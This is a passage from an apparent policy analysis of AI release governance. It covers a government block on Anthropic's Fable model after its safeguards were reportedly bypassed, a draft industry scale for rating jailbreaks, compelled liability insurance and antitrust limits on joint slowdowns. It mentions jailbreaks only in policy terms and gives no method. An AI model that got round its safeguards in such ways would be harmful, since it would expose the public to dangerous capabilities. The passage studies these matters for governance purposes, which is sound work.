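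Officials may also set a standard that no model can meet. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, the government wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, and many security experts say no such safeguards exist for any model. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. The government still had reason to take a bypass seriously, because Anthropic had repeatedly said that models like Mythos were too dangerous for the general public, and Fable's safeguards were the only thing separating it from Mythos.

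The hardest objection to answer is that officials could use this power politically. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic for months over the Pentagon's use of its models and had labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Fortune reported that two days after the order, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth posted that throwing Anthropic out of his building had been the right move. Sacks denied any connection, and no public evidence proves one. But the order was a private letter to a single company, without formal sign-off from other departments, and the department could have followed the same process to act on a grudge. Companies could abuse such a power as well. Axios didn't name the other companies that called officials, and if any of them were Anthropic's competitors, they had found an easy way to take a rival's best product off the market.

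Most of this counts against improvised vetoes more than against vetoes in general. Anthropic says it supports a government power to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and open process grounded in technical facts. After the episode, it began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on going beyond existing tools, since weaker models could do the same. Governments could use a scale like this as a stop rule. Because it would apply to the companies drafting it, officials would need to check where those companies set the levels.

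### Making companies insure the harm

Insurance changes what the company pays for taking a risk, but it gives nobody a veto. It can also give the company less reason to be careful if it knows its insurer will pay.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurance is most able to make a company more careful on balance when the company couldn't pay for the harm it causes, or when competition or bias leads its managers to neglect that harm. Both conditions are plausible at an AI company. The paper concludes that insurance could make leading developers noticeably safer, but only with help from the law. It suggests requiring cover for catastrophes rather than everyday claims, encouraging a specialist insurer or one that the developers own jointly, and forbidding a company to insure itself through its own subsidiary.

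The release inequality shows why the insurance requirement matters. In the earlier example, a company that bears 10% of a $100 billion loss releases the model now rather than give up $300 million for a fix that lowers the risk by one point. Voluntary insurance for that 10% changes little, since the fix would lower a fair premium by only $100 million. If the law made the company liable for $50 billion of the damage and required it to insure that amount, the fix would save about $500 million in premiums, more than the $300 million the company would give up.

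That works only if the premium depends on whether the company makes the fix. An insurer that sets its price once a year would have no influence on a launch three weeks away. The insurer also has to estimate the one-point reduction, although unlike the company's managers it loses money if its estimate is too optimistic. An insurer that turns strict the week before a launch may lose the contract. No private insurer could pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the premium would reflect only the part of the loss the insurer had agreed to cover.

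### Slowing down together

A delay costs a company much less if its rivals wait too. Suppose every rival in the example also waits two months. The company still gets its usual four months of high margins, worth $600 million, but two months later. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the delay costs it about $10 million. Even the company that bears a tenth of the harm would now choose to wait.

The AI company employees' letter of August 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for something in this direction but binds nobody. Employees can't commit their employer by signing an open letter, and they asked for the ability to control the pace, which is not a promise to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but their endorsements created no schedule, inspector, or penalty for a company that carries on. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within weeks, and Anthropic acted alone when it postponed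 a training run in November.

Competition law makes a binding agreement between developers difficult. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact between OpenAI and Anthropic to launch nothing before January would be an agreement to withhold products from customers. Safety motives are a weak defense. In 1978 a national society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument, holding that the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

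Each company may still pause on its own, and companies may jointly lobby for a law that slows them all. They can share safety research and write common technical standards, such as the jailbreak scale, as long as these don't become a cover for agreeing on launch dates. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. A delay required by statute would avoid the antitrust problem and would also apply to developers that refused to sign a voluntary agreement. It would not reach companies abroad unless their governments passed something similar.
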